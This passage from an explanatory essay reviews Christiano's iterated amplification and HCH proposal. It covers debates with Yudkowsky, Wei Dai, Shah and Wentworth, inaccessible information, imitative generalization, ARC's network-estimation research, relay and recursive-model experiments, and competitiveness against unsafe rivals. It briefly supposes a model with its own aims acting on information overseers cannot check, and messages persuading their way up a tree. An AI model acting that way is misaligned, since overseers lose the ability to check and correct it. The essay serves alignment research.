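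Christiano thought that spreading it across people might work. If a theory says that the world satisfies constraints A and B, one person can handle A and another B. Yudkowsky offered calculus as a counterexample, but Christiano replied that people can divide up anything they can write down formally. In his view, intuition mainly lets people quickly reach conclusions that they would reach slowly by following formal rules, and amplification followed by distillation can provide the same speed. This seems right about the house numbers, once someone has written down the theory of continued fractions. But it doesn't explain how the copies would come up with the theory, and Christiano had no worked example of them doing so.

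### Skill absorbed from data

Some skills have no formal version that could be divided into questions. Suppose a company trains an ordinary model on a million English sentences, each paired with its equivalent in a language that nobody in the HCH tree knows, and the model becomes a good translator. The people in the tree have the same pairs and can in principle learn from them too. If one person can look through 100 pairs in 15 minutes, 10,000 people can go through the whole collection and count how often an unknown word appears in pairs whose English sentence contains "river". A sentence with 20 unknown words might take 200,000 people, and they would still have to work out the grammar.

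The tree's size is only part of the problem, since nobody planned to run the whole tree. Distillation has to produce a fast model that gives the tree's answers, and those answers depend on many intermediate results, such as the counts from each half of the collection. These results are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to recompute for every question, which Christiano called the big issue in 2021. An ordinary network avoids this because training adjusts its weights until it translates well, without requiring a justification for any translation.

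People's own skills raise a similar problem. Christiano credited Wei Dai with a tight version of the argument, in which a person's brain stores a good method for some task, but the method works only on the kind of input the person learned it from. For example, a fluent translator who sees one word at a time loses most of their fluency. Christiano was willing to lose such skills as long as the tree could learn them again from data. He thought the real test was whether someone who had never learned the skill would still be universal, which is the position of the people in the tree when each sees only one word.

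In 2020 Christiano described a more general obstacle, inaccessible information, meaning facts that a trained model may hold but that people can neither check directly nor infer from what they can check. Suppose a model has learned to continue texts in a language that nobody alive can read. Developers can compare its next word with the real one, but if it labels a passage sarcastic, they cannot tell whether the label reflects what it has learned about the passage. This matters for competitiveness because a model with its own aims could act on all the information it held, while a model that served people could be rewarded only for what they could check.

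Soon afterwards he proposed a repair, now called imitative generalization. Developers search for a set of notes, z, that would help people do the task. For translation, z might be a dictionary and a grammar. They score each candidate by

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where the xᵢ are sentences in the data and the yᵢ are their correct translations. People supply both kinds of probability, or a model trained to imitate them does. The first term is how plausible people find the notes in themselves, and the second is how well people using the notes predict the translations. Developers keep the notes with the highest score and train a model to answer new questions as people with those notes would. The knowledge now comes from the data, as in ordinary training, but people decide how to apply it to cases that the data doesn't cover.

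The notes still have to contain about as much as a network would learn. For a large network they might fill a library, so people would need something like an HCH tree to consult them, which raises the earlier doubts about large trees again. People may also be unable to use a written form of some of what the network learns, such as a feel for which of two correct sentences sounds natural. Christiano considered imitative generalization a significant improvement but did not think it was "the end of the line at all".

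In 2021 Shah asked Christiano why it had taken so long. People had raised translation and flashes of insight years earlier, and Shah saw inaccessible information as mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection. Christiano replied that he had always been able to tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but until mid-2017 he had thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. He had supposed that the learning could take place inside the tree, and later that the tree might at least supply a good starting point, an "enlightened prior", for evidence to update. He had also spent a while on applied work, and he hadn't yet worked out what an overseer would need to know. By early 2018 he thought the method needed more fundamental ingredients, so he was already looking for additions when he defined ascription universality in 2019. He said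 in 2021, though, that it still wasn't "super obvious" that the original approach couldn't work.

### Explanations that no human has to follow

Neyman and colleagues write that, in ARC's research programme, an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, because only an algorithm has to read it. The algorithm should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

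A single artificial neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it outputs positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.006.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) extended this to whole networks with a simple layered structure. Its method never runs the network on an input. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, roughly how the neurons' values are distributed. It tracks averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, when more accuracy is needed, how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For networks with n neurons per layer and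 a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the required error is small enough.

The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the neuron described above. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes coming within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare for a comparable number of samples to detect, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It often takes more time than sampling, because the researchers have not seriously tried to tune it for real hardware.

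All of these networks had random, untrained weights. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC started a public contest in 2026 to improve it. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers and moved to 32 on June 18 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Trained networks are harder still, because training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method can't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply "advice" that identifies them and to update it at every training step. It aims to find this advice in no more time than it takes to train the network, which would roughly double the cost of building a system.

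Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, writes in *returning to arc* (2026) that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. Wei Dai questioned a similar assumption in 2019, but in ARC's version an algorithm does the reverse engineering. Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

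If ARC succeeded, a person in an HCH tree could use the estimator to learn, without understanding a network, how often it would do something terrible. But they would first have to define "something terrible" precisely enough for an algorithm to estimate how often it happens, so they could not just ask the estimator whether Alice is annoyed.

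## Tests of divided work, and whether HCH could keep pace with ordinary trained systems

Christiano and Shah both hoped that experiments would show how well people can divide up a hard problem. Ought ran one from September to November 2018, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving math problems by relay*. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both some insight and a working program. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work.

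The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, or 12 hours per solution, on problems that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because most relays stopped early. The average problem got only about seven turns, or 72 minutes of work, and one person working alone might well have failed on some of them in that time. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relays.

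The 41 players in the longest relay made good progress on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, but their program had one wrong line that nobody could find in ten minutes. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending a whole turn reading. That player did best when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

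Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. Shlegeris's sample puzzle was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. It can be solved by sorting the digits of each cube and looking for five that match. If one person needed five hours for this, Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. For a 45-minute puzzle, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes, work out the answer from the problem statement and explain it to the others. Wentworth later heard from a participant that players kept repeating each other's work until someone ignored the document and solved the whole problem in one turn.

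A relay is a chain rather than a tree like HCH. In 2019 Ought built software called Mosaic to test trees, with each participant seeing only one subtask. By October it had switched from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of experts' work (Ought 2019). More than 60 participants together worked over 150 hours a week, and the judges could read only 650 characters. Dividing evaluation is closer to max-HCH, where people only have to recognise a good answer, but it doesn't test whether a tree could produce the experts' work.

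### A decomposition known in advance

While the relays were running, Christiano and Dario Amodei published a test of the training method, OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). It covers five algorithmic tasks: raising permutations to powers, following sequences of assignments, searching with wildcards, finding shortest paths, and keeping track of which items belong to the same group. An algorithm supplied the small steps in place of a human, and the model learned from answers assembled from its own earlier ones.

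Suppose the model can find the shortest route between any two points up to four steps apart. To find routes of up to eight steps, we can join two of these routes at every possible midpoint and keep the shortest result. These longer routes become the next training examples. Ten rounds of doubling would take the model from single steps to routes of 1,024 steps. On all five tasks, the model did about as well as one trained directly on correct answers.

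This was a fair test of distillation, since errors could have built up from round to round. But it tested little of the dispute with Yudkowsky, who doubted that people who lack the key idea could find a useful way to split a problem. The researchers already knew that a shortest route through a midpoint consists of two shortest routes, so nobody had to discover how to split the problem. Each task also had a fast algorithm for the model to learn.

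### Would the tree behave like a bureaucracy?

Wentworth discussed the relay results in a deliberately harsh 2022 essay that he did not fully endorse. He thinks anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people would have expected the relays to fail. In one of his examples, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. He expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two together, even though people have had centuries and plenty of money to improve such collaborations. He accepts that production lines divide work well, but a tree meant to solve AI alignment has to divide every part of that problem, and he thinks a single part that people can't divide would ruin the result.

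A commenter who had worked on hardware teams blamed leaky abstractions, which are simplified descriptions of one part of a project that omit details someone else turns out to need. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. In the commenter's experience, ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the project. The commenter thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

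Wentworth also worried about persuasive messages. Someone far down the tree might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. This message has about a one in a million chance of climbing twenty levels if each reader passes it on half the time, but about a one in eight chance if each reader passes it on nine times out of ten. A large tree may produce many such messages, and even if everyone means well, the ones that reach the top will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true.

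Wei Dai thought Wentworth was too quick to apply lessons from existing organizations. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of firms and markets to people wanting different things, whereas copies of one person would want the same things. Wentworth replied that people in startups of about 20, who mostly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, whose members spent hours each week negotiating what they could do. They then agreed to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, after which they negotiated much less. They had trusted each other, but had found it hard to know how much an outing was worth to someone else.

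Wei Dai answered that a tree with unlimited free labour could work such things out. This is a good defence of HCH with an unlimited budget, but it is less helpful for Christiano's target, which allows the tree only a constant multiple of its rival's budget.

Shah added that developers would use the same model everywhere in the tree, so they would have to design a good protocol only once, while a company has to teach its procedures to every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH depends on such protocols, people should be testing them now. Shah also pointed out that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the tree approximates one with 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

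The relay players shared an aim, so their results are some evidence that a shared aim isn't enough. But they were different people with no practised protocol, and no more than 41 of them worked on any problem. OpenAI's study had identical workers, a fixed protocol and large implicit trees. It succeeded, but its problems had no leaky abstractions. Neither experiment tested whether persuasive messages would spread.

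### The price of imitation and safe distillation

Even if a tree of people could do the work, developers would have to train a fast model to match it, using a method they trust. Wei Dai doubted that this approach could compete, because someone who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who optimizes for both efficiency and safety. Another commenter suggested comparing any version of iterated amplification with an altered version that replaces the safe distillation step with the most capable training method available, whether or not anyone trusts the result. The commenter expected the altered version to win.

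The important question is how much it wins by. The commenter guessed that if OpenAI could build a system with general human-level abilities in X years while ignoring safety, it would have a 5% chance of being able to build an aligned one by amplification within 2X years, 30% within 10X, and 60% within 100X. These estimates assumed a narrow version of the method, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes that safe, and a broader version might do better.

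Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017 he wrote that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that amplification could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning. Such agents learn which actions earn reward without building an explicit model of their surroundings. He made this estimate before he began looking for additions to the method, and it was not his probability that HCH is universal or could match every possible reasoner.

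Imitation is also a disadvantage, because a model trained to copy what a person does in 15 minutes gets no reward for doing something better, while ordinary reinforcement learning rewards whatever works. All of the improvement has to come from dividing work across the tree, so each round of division must add more capability than distillation loses.

### Models that call themselves

Developers have since built systems that look much more like an HCH tree. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model. The model writes programs that inspect pieces of the text and send them to other models, which can sometimes make calls of their own. On a test that requires comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the programming tools but no calls to other models, it scored 43.9. Allowing one, two and three levels of calls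 raised the score to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. The tools provided much of the improvement, and dividing the work among models added a good deal more.

Extra levels did not help every model. On another test, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model often wrote faulty code and that further calls spread its errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction using two other open models, also describes redundant calls and a huge increase in the amount of text generated.

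Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of parts that depend on one another. They ran it alone, as a recursive system that had to find its own way to divide each problem, and as a recursive system with hints about how to do so. It solved these percentages of the problems:

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
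| Recursive, no hints | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did much worse than the undivided model until someone told it how to split the work. Finding the split was harder than carrying it out, which supports Yudkowsky's side, at least for that model. Newer models may need fewer such hints.

In one sense, a problem can always be split usefully. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a model that calls itself can solve any problem a computer can solve in T steps, even if each call sees only the problem and a number of extra symbols proportional to log T. One of the paper's proofs simulates a Turing machine by having each call answer a question about one place on the tape at one moment.

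But the total work may be enormous. If every such question needs answers about three neighbouring places one step earlier, going back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion questions at the lowest level alone, although the whole tree contains only 441 different questions. Storing answers for reuse avoids most of this repetition, but the basic recursive model doesn't include storage. The theorem therefore removes the worry that some problems can't be divided at all, but not Wei Dai's worry about how much work this takes.

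Seeing only part of a problem can even be an advantage. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read all of their earlier reasoning with models that read only the current subproblem. With enough training data, the two did about equally well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the models that read only the current subproblem stayed accurate, while those that read everything failed because they had learned shortcuts, such as copying a nearby number that happened to match the answer. But this advantage depends on the right answer to each subproblem following from its description alone, which it doesn't when abstractions are leaky.

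### A million steps without an error

The bug that defeated 41 relay players illustrates a general difficulty. Ought notes that the more calls a tree makes to people, the more likely it is that one goes wrong, so a larger tree also has to be more reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, achieved this reliability on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model made one move, and the system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted.

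For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and there is only one likely wrong answer, the probability that a lead of k votes picks the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong and the winning answer must lead by three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. An attempt at the whole puzzle would then fail about one time in 1,000, whereas without voting it would almost certainly fail. The computation required rises only slightly faster than the number of moves.

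Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. Their success is therefore much better evidence against the objection about accumulating errors than against the objection about Ramanujan. Voting also requires mistakes that differ between replies. Exact copies of one person, given the same question in the same state, would all make the same mistake. If an imitation of the person had some randomness, voting could correct its slips, but probably not a misunderstanding the person always has.

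### Teams with a fixed amount of computation

Comparisons that hold computation equal are more relevant to competitiveness. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents and teams in 260 configurations, with the same tools and amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Errors also grew more in teams whose members worked independently than in teams with a coordinator who checked the results.

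Talking takes effort too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that efficiency does not rise steadily as a team grows, and proposes more structured communication to control the overhead. In a group of 2,047 people who may all talk to each other, there are about 2.1 million possible conversations, while an HCH tree of that size has only 2,046 links between a person and the one who asked them a question. But the hardware commenter thought that constant talking made his teams work.

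Very large teams can nevertheless produce original research. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, solving a problem that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, including a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

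Developers trained these agents to get good results as well as to imitate people, and such training can produce skills no person could demonstrate or explain. An agent proving a theorem can use everything its network has learned, including inaccessible information, and can work for much longer than 15 minutes. The Navier–Stokes proof therefore shows what a large team of models can do, but doesn't show whether a tree of human imitators could do the same.

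It also makes the competition harder for HCH. Developers who ignore safety can divide work among thousands of copies of a model too, so Christiano's rival could be a group of models rather than one large network. If they put more capable models in the same tree, HCH needs better protocols or a larger budget to keep up.
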